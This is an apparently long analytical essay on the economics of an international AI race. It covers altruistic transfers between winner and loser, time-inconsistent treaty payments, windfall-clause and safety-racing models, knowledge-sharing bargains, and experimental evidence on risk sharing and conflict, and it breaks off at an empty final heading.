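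The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma. A helper who will be unable to refuse aid later encourages the recipient to neglect its own position now. In the AI race, the recipient has almost no incentive to improve its position. A winner with logarithmic utility and a weight of 0.01 on the loser's utility tops the loser up to about 1% of everything the two countries hold. If the loser has saved one more unit, it ends up with only about 0.01 unit more, because the winner reduces its gift by the rest. At a weight of 0.2, the loser would keep about a sixth of each unit saved. The loser keeps all of each further unit only once it has more than about 100 units.

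This could make the race more reckless. Suppose a country can either keep 9 units in reserve or spend them on chips for a final sprint. If it loses to a selfish rival, the reserve leaves it with 10 units instead of 1, a gain of one point of utility. If it loses to a rival that gives the country's welfare a weight of 0.01, the reserve raises its final holdings only from 99.0 to 99.1 units, so it risks almost nothing by spending the reserve.

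### Whether to give first or last

Giving last sometimes works. The economist Gary Becker argued that a selfish child will act for the good of the whole family if a loving parent hands out money afterwards, a result known as the rotten kid theorem. This seems to contradict Buchanan's advice. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) works out when each is right. Giving first gets the altruist her preferred outcome if and only if small changes in the recipient's behaviour affect only the recipient. Giving last does so if and only if the recipient cannot change how much it costs the altruist to make him better off.

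A country's decision to build up a reserve mostly affects itself, so the winner should settle its gift first. Sabotage is different. Suppose the loser could gain 5 units by an attack that costs the winner 1,000. If the winner's gift comes last, the total shrinks by 995 units and the loser's 1% share by about 10, so it has no reason to attack. If it has already received everything it will ever get, it gains 5 units by attacking. (King Lear, who gave his daughters the kingdom and then expected gratitude, is the usual warning.)

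Before the race ends, neither country knows whether it will be the giver. A treaty can still have the same effect as giving first, by basing the payment on who wins and not on how much the loser has saved. Even the modest treaty that hands over a tenth of the prize would raise the loser to 1,000 units, far above the level to which a winner with a weight of 0.01 would top it up. The loser would then keep the full benefit of its savings.

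A recipient can spend a payment and ask for more. Barczyk and Kredler (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers*, follow two altruists with logarithmic utility who can save, spend and give forever, but cannot commit themselves. They prove that, unless altruism is perfect, a rich donor never makes a gift that lifts a poor recipient out of poverty and leaves both living on their own means from then on, because the donor can see that the recipient would squander the money and come back. In the outcome they consider most realistic, which requires some uncertainty, the donor gives nothing until the recipient has run out of money, and can then control how fast the recipient spends. Both the donor and the recipient make poor saving decisions long before any gift is made. Paying the loser's share under a treaty in instalments would limit how much the loser could squander,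 and the winner could hold back some of the payment as protection against sabotage.

A winner could also get round the problem by giving in kind, for example by building power stations or hospitals that the loser cannot easily sell to pay for consumption. This works best when the loser has few savings, because a country with large reserves can respond to a new hospital by spending that much more of them on consumption. Gifts of AI services have a drawback for the recipient, since a winner that can switch the service off keeps power over the country that uses it.

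A country might also put someone less generous in charge of giving. If a custodian with a weight of 0.001 decided the gift, the loser would get about 10 units instead of 99, and would keep in full anything it had saved beyond 10. Deterrence would also improve, with the required chance of failure falling from 14% to about 9%. But the loser would be much worse off, and at even odds the race would be worth only about 316 units to each country, down from 990. A winning government that cared more about the loser than its custodian did would also want to overrule the custodian as soon as the race was over. A custodian whom nobody can overrule raises the same problems as an independent enforcer of the treaty.

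### Plans that outlive their makers

Over several generations, a country can fail to keep a plan that nobody outside it threatens. Suppose each generation feels an extra preference for itself over all its descendants. Phelps and Pollak described this in 1968 with a formula that Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, take as their starting point. A generation living at date τ maximises

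u(x_τ) + β × [δu(x_τ+1) + δ²u(x_τ+2) + …].

Here x is consumption, δ is the ordinary discount for each step into the future, and β is a further discount on everyone who comes later. If β is 1, plans are consistent over time. Suppose that β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, and that a treaty payment will cost the next generation 3 points and, by keeping the peace, gain the generation after it 5 points. Today's generation counts the cost as 1.35 and the benefit as 2.03, so it wants its children to pay. When the payment falls due, the children count the cost as 3 and the benefit as 2.25, so they would rather not pay.

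Sáez-Martí and Weibull show that this apparent selfishness can come from caring about distant descendants. Suppose parents give a weight of 0.4 to their children's welfare and 0.16, the square of 0.4, to their grandchildren's. The children also give a weight of 0.4 to the grandchildren's welfare, so the grandchildren's consumption matters to the parents twice, once directly and once through the children, for a total weight of 0.32. The parents therefore think the grandchildren should count 80% as much as the children, but once the children are in charge, they count the grandchildren only 40% as much as themselves. Parents would make consistent plans if they cared about later generations only through their children's welfare.

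A treaty helps here because it gives somebody outside the country a claim to the payment. The children can quietly abandon their parents' savings plan, but a foreign creditor will object if they stop paying. A treaty gives less protection to shared investments, such as a fund that both countries build up for their descendants, because the governments of the day could agree to spend the money themselves and the descendants would have no say.

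Concern for foreigners' descendants creates a problem that a treaty could solve more completely. *Cross-dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje, 2020) models parallel families or social groups that each save for their own descendants and also care about the others'. Suppose each generation in two countries gives a weight of 0.6 to the next generation at home and 0.2 to the next generation abroad. Each country then values the other's saving too, but neither takes this into account when deciding how much to save, so both save too little. When the countries act separately, each generation counts its children 60% as much as itself and its grandchildren 67% as much as its children, so its plans are also inconsistent over time. If the countries save as though they were one, each generation counts 80% as much as the one before, which is efficient and consistent. Both governments gain from such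 an agreement when they sign it, though each would still have to trust the other to keep saving.

Inconsistency can also arise within a single generation, even if every member of the government makes consistent plans. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of Constantine and Patience, who decide together by adding up their utilities. Constantine counts each day half as much as the day before, and Patience counts it 80% as much. Offered 10 units each now or 15 each tomorrow, they compare a total of 20 with 19.5 and take the 10 now. If both options are a day further off, they compare 13 with 13.35 and plan to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they take the 10.

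Jackson and Yariv prove that when members of a group differ in patience, any rule that combines their preferences and respects unanimous wishes is either inconsistent over time or follows a single member. Majority voting instead produces cycles. In their experiments, where one person chose for a group with mixed patience, three quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. A cabinet could therefore sincerely approve a schedule of payments to a defeated rival, then vote to postpone each payment when it fell due.

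Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the theorem assumes the group judges the future the same way at every date. A group can be consistent if its members' influence shifts over time in a way fixed at the start. Constantine and Patience would begin as equals, but Constantine's share of the influence would fall to 38% after one day and about 9% after five. They would then still want to wait when the day came. Millner and Heal concede that this arrangement is less plausible between generations. An impatient party also seems unlikely to accept less and less say in each new government. A treaty with fixed dates and amounts is a more practical solution, provided that missing a payment carries a penalty.

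Altruism may also vary from one government to the next. Suppose a treaty's signatories have a weight of 0.01, but there is an even chance that the government in power after the race will have a weight of zero. The loser would then get either 99 units or 1. With logarithmic utility this gamble is worth about 10 units, so the loser would be better off with a guaranteed payment of 11 than relying on the winner's goodwill. A generous government also has reason to want such a guarantee, because it cannot otherwise ensure that its successors will be generous. But the guarantee is most needed for a selfish successor, which is also the hardest to bind. If that successor believes the other country still has a weight of 0.01, it will break an equal split unless the chance of failure is at least 15%, twice what it would take if both were selfish.

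## Models of AI competition in which the prize is shared

In the bargaining models so far, the 10,000 units exist whatever the two countries do, and a treaty only changes who gets them. But a race can destroy the prize, for example if a country in a hurry releases an AI system that nobody can control. A treaty that makes this less likely benefits even countries that don't mind risk. Suppose racing has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, and a treaty to split the prize equally would cut that chance to 5%. If each country is equally likely to win the race, a country with linear utility values the race at 4,000 units and the treaty at 4,750. Without the risk of catastrophe, it would value both at 5,000 and gain nothing from the treaty.

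Sharing the prize may itself reduce the danger, because a country has less to gain by rushing if it will receive a decent share even when it loses. Economists have studied this mostly for companies, starting from a proposal about corporate giving.

### A pledge to give away extreme profits

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits reach an unprecedented level, such as 1% of gross world product (the world's total economic output). Their illustrative schedule applies a different rate to each slice of profits, like an income tax. A company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of it, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

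Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profits. A winner whose profits equalled the entire world product would owe about 47% of them, which is close to an equal split.

Companies might sign because the pledge costs little while a windfall looks unlikely, and it could immediately bring goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of expropriation. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company will be less willing to sign once it has a clear prospect of a windfall. They also concede that a company this rich might bribe or threaten the pledge's enforcers, which is a commitment problem. Their definition of a "firm" can include a nation, but they analyse private companies, and their main concerns are unemployment and inequality.

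### Less to lose, less reason to rush

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that the same pledge could make a race safer. They add it to a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how bad losing is compared with disaster.

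If the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses the highest safety that will not tempt the runner-up to overtake it. Let the leader's safety be s and its lead in capability be Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can expect about s − Δ from winning. Losing gives it (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader therefore chooses

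s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner must donate half the prize, and each company considers the donation 20% as bad as a disaster. The pledge makes a safe win worth 0.9 instead of 1. But half the prize now goes to the same causes whoever wins, so effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.47. A pledge of about 65% would remove the danger and raise the leader's payoff to 0.87.

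The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each company compares everyone signing with no one signing. Suppose two companies with enmity of 0.5 don't yet know their capabilities, which can be anywhere between 0 and 2. Without the pledge, the formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 each. If they pledge the whole prize, they have nothing left to race for and the danger disappears. They gain from this as long as they consider the donation no more than 42% as bad as a disaster.

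With five companies the chance of disaster is 45%, and they would sign even if they considered the donation 67% as bad as a disaster. They would then be willing to sign although they would rather see a rival win than make the donation. A dangerous race makes the pledge more attractive because there is more to save. (Bova and colleagues advise against making a race more dangerous in order to get signatures.)

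They also consider companies that join late, when everyone's capabilities are known. A partial pledge is then often enough to make the race safe, and the leader prefers the smallest one that does. They conclude that companies often have a stronger reason to join late than early, which makes an early pledge credible, because withdrawing would bring the danger back.

That is too optimistic about leaders who are far ahead. A company whose lead is at least e can already be perfectly safe and still win, so a pledge only costs it money. In the example with two companies, the leader is this far ahead 56% of the time. If both had pledged everything and considered the donation 20% as bad as a disaster, the leader would want to withdraw 64% of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues' worry about clear front-runners therefore still applies in this model. The model also assumes that the winner pays.

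### From companies to countries

Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than companies to future research. A treaty between two countries needs only two signatures, but no court can enforce it. It would also pay the loser directly instead of giving to good causes, which would reduce enmity by making winning less valuable and losing less painful. How much this helps depends on how risk-averse and altruistic the countries are.

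If each country ranks losing halfway between winning and catastrophe, enmity is 0.5. The table shows the results of the safety formula under this assumption for the race for 10,000 units when the leader is ahead by 0.1.

| Arrangement | Enmity, logarithmic utility | Chance of avoiding disaster | Enmity, linear utility | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish countries, no treaty | 0.50 | 20% | 0.50 | 20% |
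| Altruism weight of 0.01, no treaty | 0.25 | 41% | 0.49 | 20% |
| Selfish countries, loser gets 10% | 0.12 | 83% | 0.42 | 24% |
| Equal split | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

If utility is logarithmic, handing over a tenth of the prize removes most of the motive to cut corners on safety, and even the amount that a slightly altruistic winner would give voluntarily doubles the chance of avoiding disaster. Sharing helps much less if utility is linear, unless the split is nearly equal.

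In this model, a promise to share helps even when the countries doubt it will be kept. If both see only an even chance that the winner will hand over the promised tenth, the chance of avoiding disaster under logarithmic utility is 32%, compared with 20% without a treaty. The benefit comes before any transfer is due, because the countries slow down in response to what they expect.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. In their model, more enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. Most other changes can increase or reduce it. Making the technology safer can even raise the total risk, because states respond by deploying more powerful and dangerous versions. They also find that a hostile laggard is most reckless when it is still close enough to win by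 cutting corners.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

The winner of a race might refuse to pay afterwards, but a leader could also pay the laggard while the race is still going on. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain of this kind between two states. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to use civilian nuclear technology.)

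In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a lasting benefit and the other a lasting loss. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both resume racing permanently.

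The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents. The leader never shares the last discovery. The laggard gives up the main prize in exchange for benefits along the way, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's generosity after the race.

Whether a bargain is possible often depends on how far behind the laggard is. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out even without a bargain. When they are worth more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and the leader will share only with a laggard that might overtake it. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, because a laggard one discovery behind would rather race and a leader three or more ahead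 would rather keep everything.

High stakes can make this bargain possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's loss in that example from 4 to 1 and change nothing else, the leader is no longer willing to share, whatever the size of the gap. A voluntary gift that reduced the loser's loss could have the same effect, so altruism might make the race safer but also remove the leader's reason to trade.

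Paying the laggard to stop researching can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays but shares no technology, the gap widens with every discovery until the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the money. The leader will then stop paying. Expecting this, the laggard would return to the race just before that point. The deal then unravels like an agreement with an end date, and neither side accepts it at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard remains able to race.

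Sharing knowledge works better than paying cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. If discoveries are rare, the laggard can expect payments to last a long time, and a cash deal may hold. In some cases only cash works.

A bargain can hold without perfect information. Stafford and Trager find cases in which the laggard keeps the bargain even though it could research in secret, because the cost and the risk of accidents outweigh its chance of winning. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can instead promise to share one at fixed intervals. This arrangement may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is cheating.

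### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Competitors also hurry because each bears only part of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates this motive from the contest for the prize. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three own. Reaching the end of this period early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize worth half of the three laboratories' combined final value.

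In Gan's model, three laboratories bound by one rule accept an extra month of delay if it lowers cumulative risk, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, by at least 0.25 percentage points. That reduction just compensates them for waiting. A laboratory that is racing requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again compensate it for waiting, 0.5 arise because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and about 7.5 come from the contest.

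Gan also considers a case in which the contested prize is a quarter of the laboratories' combined value instead of half. An agreement to pool half of the prize and divide it equally would have exactly this effect.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the whole prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half of the prize pooled | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
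| Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Whole prize pooled | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each laboratory already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes the remaining 39%. The two figures average 65%. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effect on risk, so removing either one closes much of the gap.

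These numbers describe a scenario in which racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that split. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5% to 10%, although the surveys did not ask them to assume development at full speed.

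Gan's laboratories are selfish and risk-neutral. If they instead valued their final wealth by its square root, and a catastrophe at zero, they would behave exactly as if half of the prize were pooled, and the risk would fall to 49%. Altruism towards competitors has a much smaller effect. If each laboratory gave the others' payoffs a weight of 0.01, the reduction in risk it would require to accept a month's delay would fall only from 8.3 to 8.0 percentage points. The losers in this model keep a quarter as much as the winner, so they are never badly off enough for a small weight to matter much.

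Safety rules that don't change the prize reduce risk less than one might expect. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% makes them race harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety audits in September 2026, not to change the pace of the race.

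A competitor can have some effect by slowing down alone. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which rivals also slow down when one competitor convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and a limit adopted by one laboratory alone achieves 27% of what it would achieve if it bound every laboratory.

### When rivals slow down without a treaty

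Rivals may hold back out of self-interest if the danger is great enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no danger as long as neither company gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or rises as the company gets further ahead of safety research.

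Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half of the companies' top speed. If getting ahead of safety research brings disaster at a rate below 0.5, the companies will not hold back permanently. If the rate is above 1, an all-out race cannot last, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. Between 0.5 and 1, the companies may either hold back or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. When they hold back, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research.

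The lower limit depends on what the companies gain by advancing together, and the upper limit on what one gains by advancing alone. Sharing the prize mainly affects the upper limit. If a deal reduced the benefit of a company's own progress from 2 to 1.5 and the harm from its rival's progress from 1 to 0.5, the upper limit would fall from 1 to 0.75 and the lower limit would stay at 0.5. Sharing would therefore prevent some races that neither company wants, but it would not lead them to slow down when the danger is low. Risk aversion would do both. If the companies valued profits by their square root and the danger were constant once they were ahead of safety, both limits would halve.

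Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in their model care only about their own profits, and they note that holding back would be easier if companies also cared about society's losses from a disaster. A government presumably counts its own citizens' lives, so it should take the danger more seriously than a company does, even if it cares nothing for foreigners. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single encounter between the two countries, where each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding a shared risk of catastrophe that builds up over time could make cooperation possible.

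Hidden progress makes restraint harder. In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company sees its rival's new systems only when the rival deploys them, after a delay. A company that cheats can use the delay to build a lead that it keeps even if its rival then races too. When the danger is in the middle range, the companies can hold back only if the delay is short enough. Raising the rate of disaster from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long, given the growth rates above, the discount rate from one of their examples and a constant danger. Outside evaluators who can see internal models would shorten the delay.

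Secret cheating becomes more of a problem the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models verified restraint between countries. Computing power keeps growing while the countries hold back, so a country that cheats in secret needs less and less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped, and the other country has less time to respond. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In one of Gan's examples, this holds for almost nineteen months. The country that gains less sets the limit, so a promise to share the prize could give that country more reason to pay for inspections.

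## What laboratory experiments show

Few governments have faced anything like an AI race, so it is hard to check whether they would behave as these models assume. Researchers have instead put students and villagers into small versions of the same situations, with real money at stake. Because these people risked modest sums and acted only for themselves, the size of an effect is weak evidence of how a great power would behave. We can learn more from the direction of an effect and the conditions that reverse it.

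### Sharing while luck keeps changing

In *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, Charness and Genicot (2008) paired 94 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, both members of a pair received a fixed income, and a random draw gave one of them an extra 200 units. Each could then send the other any amount, but neither had to, and they could not talk. The computer might end the pairing after any round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The experimenters paid each person for one randomly chosen round, so a good round could not make up for a bad one, and cautious people had a reason to want insurance in every round.

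When both partners had the same fixed income, a gift of 100 units would have made them equal. Lucky partners gave 28 on average when the pairing had an 80% chance of continuing, and 55 when it had a 90% chance. Altruism alone would not explain the difference, because the unlucky partner's need was the same in both cases.

More cautious people also gave more. Before the main game, each person chose how much of 100 units to stake on a gamble with an even chance of paying two and a half times the stake. In the main game, someone who had staked 30 gave about 26 units more after a lucky draw than someone who had staked 80. Charness and Genicot used the stakes to calculate the gifts that selfish partners could sustain without enforcement. The table compares these with the median gifts made by people with equal fixed incomes.

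| | Predicted, 80% chance of continuing | Actual | Predicted, 90% chance of continuing | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious people | 12 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| Less cautious people | 0 | 15 | 31 | 20 |

Participants shared a little even when the theory allowed for almost no sharing, but they did not share equally when they could have sustained an equal split.

The gamble also shows that curvature is hard to measure. If we treat the gamble as a person's only income, γ is about 0.32 for the more cautious group and 0.17 for the less cautious one. When Charness and Genicot add the $17 that people could expect to earn in the session, the figures rise to 1.29 and 0.81. In the race for 10,000 units at even odds, a country with a γ of 0.32 would need about 3,600 units to give up racing, while one with a γ of 1.29 would need only about 9, even though both estimates come from the same choices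 by the same people. An estimate for a government would depend just as heavily on what we assumed it already owned.

The theory predicted that pairs with fixed incomes of 20 and 120 would share more than pairs with 70 each, because the poorer partner needs insurance badly enough to give a lot in return. They shared less. The average gift after a lucky draw was about 34 units in the unequal pairs, compared with 48 in the equal ones, and the poorer partners gave least. Charness and Genicot suggest that people find it easier to establish give-and-take with someone in the same position, or that the poorer partner still feels poor after a lucky draw. Similarly, a country that thinks history has treated it badly might still feel poor after an AI windfall.

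Some people sent small gifts even when they had been unlucky, which the theory gives them no reason to do. For each extra 10 units that an unlucky player sent in the first round, the partner tended to send about 4.5 more units after lucky draws in later rounds. Gifts from lucky players had less effect per unit, perhaps because they were a weaker sign of good intentions. A country that is behind might therefore gain more from a small early concession than it gives up.

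These partners were strangers by design, but personal ties can partly replace legal enforcement. In *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2018) ran high-stakes games in 34 Indian villages, choosing at random who played together and whether their agreements were enforced. Socially close pairs cooperated even without enforcement, but distant pairs, which rival powers resemble much more, did not. A Colombian experiment, *Risk pooling risk preferences and social networks*, similarly suggests that where trust is low, people may be unable to gain from pooling risk with others who share their attitude to it.

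### Joining a pool that others can leave

The experiment in Barr and Genicot's *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (2008) is more like a treaty, because people had to decide whether to join a group before they knew how their gambles would turn out. *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr, 2003) gives an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, with 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages. On the first day, each person chose one of six gambles and won the larger prize by guessing correctly which of a researcher's hands held a blue counter. They were to play again the next day, and in 20 of the villages they could first form groups that would split their winnings equally.

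The rules for leaving a group varied by village. In eight villages, nobody could leave. In six, members could leave secretly after learning their own result. In another six, they could leave only by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting.

When membership was binding, 31% of villagers stayed out of groups. When members could leave secretly, 59% stayed out, as one would expect if people doubted that winners would share. But when members could leave only in public, about two thirds stayed out, and those who joined formed smaller groups. This happened even though public exit made promises more reliable, with only one of 34 winners leaving, compared with seven of 32 when exit was secret.

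Openness therefore improved compliance but not participation. Barr's figures imply that under either rule, about 36% of villagers both joined a group and stayed in it. Barr suggests that people may have feared giving in to temptation and being shamed for it, or may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a neighbour who cheated. Barr and Genicot also point out that punishing a neighbour also harms the punisher.

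Inspections might have a similar effect on an AI treaty. A government that expects to be tempted to cheat may prefer not to sign an agreement that would expose it, and one that fears a confrontation may prefer not to know about its partner's violations. But this is only a limited reason to avoid inspections, because a government would gain little from a treaty that its rival could secretly abandon after winning the AI race.

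Barr also found that people who had won on the first day joined smaller groups on the second. Many of them said they had avoided the previous day's losers, although everyone had the same chances in the second game. If governments reason like this, a country with an early lead may refuse to pool risks with one that is behind, even when the lead is weak evidence of who will win.

Hidden investments, as well as broken promises, can prevent pooling. In *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions*, Ligon and Schechter ran giving games in rural Paraguay, varying what the players knew and what they could choose. In most villages, people behaved as though the main problem was that neighbours could hide their investments. In others, they behaved as though the main problem was that they could not make binding promises. No single model explained every village.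 Similarly, hidden laboratories may be the bigger problem for one pair of countries and weak enforcement for another.

### When one side is about to become stronger

In the experiments with random income, a partner who was unlucky in one round might be lucky in the next. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model, in which the balance of power shifts permanently. In each round, student A proposed how to divide a one-point prize with student B, who accepted or refused. If B refused, each lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% from then on. After each round, the chance of another was 30% for half of the 72 students and 70% for the other half.

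With the longer future, B should refuse every offer. Refusing immediately is worth about 2.1 points to B on average, while accepting is worth at most about 1.6. Even if B gets the whole prize this round, its weaker position will then earn it only 0.24 points in each later round. With the shorter future, B should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

Once the students had some experience, B refused 61% of offers of 0.7 or more when the future was long and 35% when it was short. Across offers of every size, the refusal rates were closer, at 63% and 51%, and the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.08). In the students' first run through the game, the overall refusal rates had been almost identical. The students seem to have learned with experience to fight while they were still strong.

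Participants departed from the theory in two ways. When peace was possible, A offered only 0.63 on average, even with experience, which was too little to secure it. But when in theory B should have refused every offer, B still accepted 39% of the generous ones. A rising country might therefore provoke an avoidable conflict by offering too little, while a declining one might be more patient than Fearon's model implies.

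A country may also choose conflict when neither side is rising. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports an experiment in which 72 students competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points in every round. If both settled, they split the prize and each spent 30 points on arms, which left each with 20. If either fought, a random draw picked the winner, and the fight destroyed 30 points of that round's prize. In every later round, the winner received all 100 points and spent nothing on arms, while the loser received nothing.

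| Chance of another round | Average points from settling | Average points from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The pairs in Los Angeles roughly doubled their gifts when they expected to interact for longer. In this game, a longer future made fighting more common, because a single victory settled everything that came after it. A race for a decisive strategic advantage resembles this game more than it resembles the random draws, so reminding two governments of their long future together could make them more determined to win, although diplomats often hope that such a future will lead countries to cooperate.

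The first row of the table is also worrying, because about a quarter of choices were to fight even though fighting made no financial sense when there was only one round. Either student could start a fight, so these choices prevented a settlement in half of the pairs.

Much of the temptation to fight came from how much the students had to spend on arms. By McBride and Skaperdas's formula, fighting is the better choice on average when the chance of another round is above one third. If the students had spent 5 points on arms in each round instead of 30, that threshold would have been three quarters. A treaty that lets both countries spend less on the race would therefore weaken the case for ending it by force. More destructive weapons could have a similar effect. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith and colleagues (2014) argue that cooperation is more likely if the damage from a fight grows with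 the amount of arms.

The experiment probably exaggerates how attractive a fight would be to a government. Losing cost a student less than a dollar, so students had little reason to be cautious, whereas a country might lose its independence. The students also made one choice for the whole match, so they could not build trust or respond to a threat.

Officials might behave differently from the students in Tingley's experiment. He expects people with more experience of shifting power to reach the calculated strategy sooner, which in this game means refusing sooner. He also notes that conservatives tend to support preventive attacks more than liberals do, and that his students leaned liberal. Either difference could change how often people fight, but he sees no reason why it would reverse the effect of a longer future. A cabinet could also behave differently from an individual official, since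 its members would have to agree before it acted.

People seem reluctant to use threats as forcefully as they could. In Chlass and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), the person receiving an offer could commit beforehand to refuse bad ones. In theory, this gives her as much bargaining power as someone making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. People did make these commitments, but they demanded less than people making take-it-or-leave-it offers typically do. This restraint should make two sides less likely to commit to incompatible demands. Governments that delegated their threats to AI systems could lose that protection unless the systems were equally restrained.

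### Generous people in repeated games

A treaty might hold even if the winner isn't altruistic, whereas a voluntary gift depends on the winner's altruism. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) compared how 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area, behaved in two games that separate altruism from other reasons to cooperate.

The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. Each round had a seven in eight chance of leading to another. The computer also reversed one choice in eight at random, so players could not tell whether a partner's failure to cooperate was deliberate. Afterwards each player divided $6 with a stranger from a later session,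 which is called a dictator game because the stranger has no say.

When cooperation gave the partner only 3 units, selfish players could not sustain it, and people who gave more to the stranger also cooperated more. When it gave the partner 4 units or more, selfish players could sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it, and how much people gave to the stranger no longer predicted whether they cooperated. Most people said that earning more in the long run had mattered more to them than helping their partner or doing the right thing.

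Goodwill between governments would then matter least while they still need each other, and most once one of them has won and has no selfish reason to pay. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. It comes from the 72 people in the sessions with the smallest benefit, and a dictator game measures altruism only roughly, since small changes in how experimenters present it affect how much people give.

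Dreber and colleagues also tested whether generous people were more lenient toward defectors. Generous people were no more likely than others to overlook several defections before retaliating. They were more willing to resume cooperation after retaliating, but only when the benefit of cooperation was smallest. By contrast, in the experiment with American students cited by Hwang and Bowles, more altruistic people spent slightly less on punishing others. The random errors may explain the difference, because they made it profitable to overlook a few defections when cooperation was valuable, which gave selfish people as much reason to be lenient as generous ones. In theory, altruism can make threats unbelievable, but these two experiments suggest that the effect is small among ordinary people.

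### Agreeing now to give later

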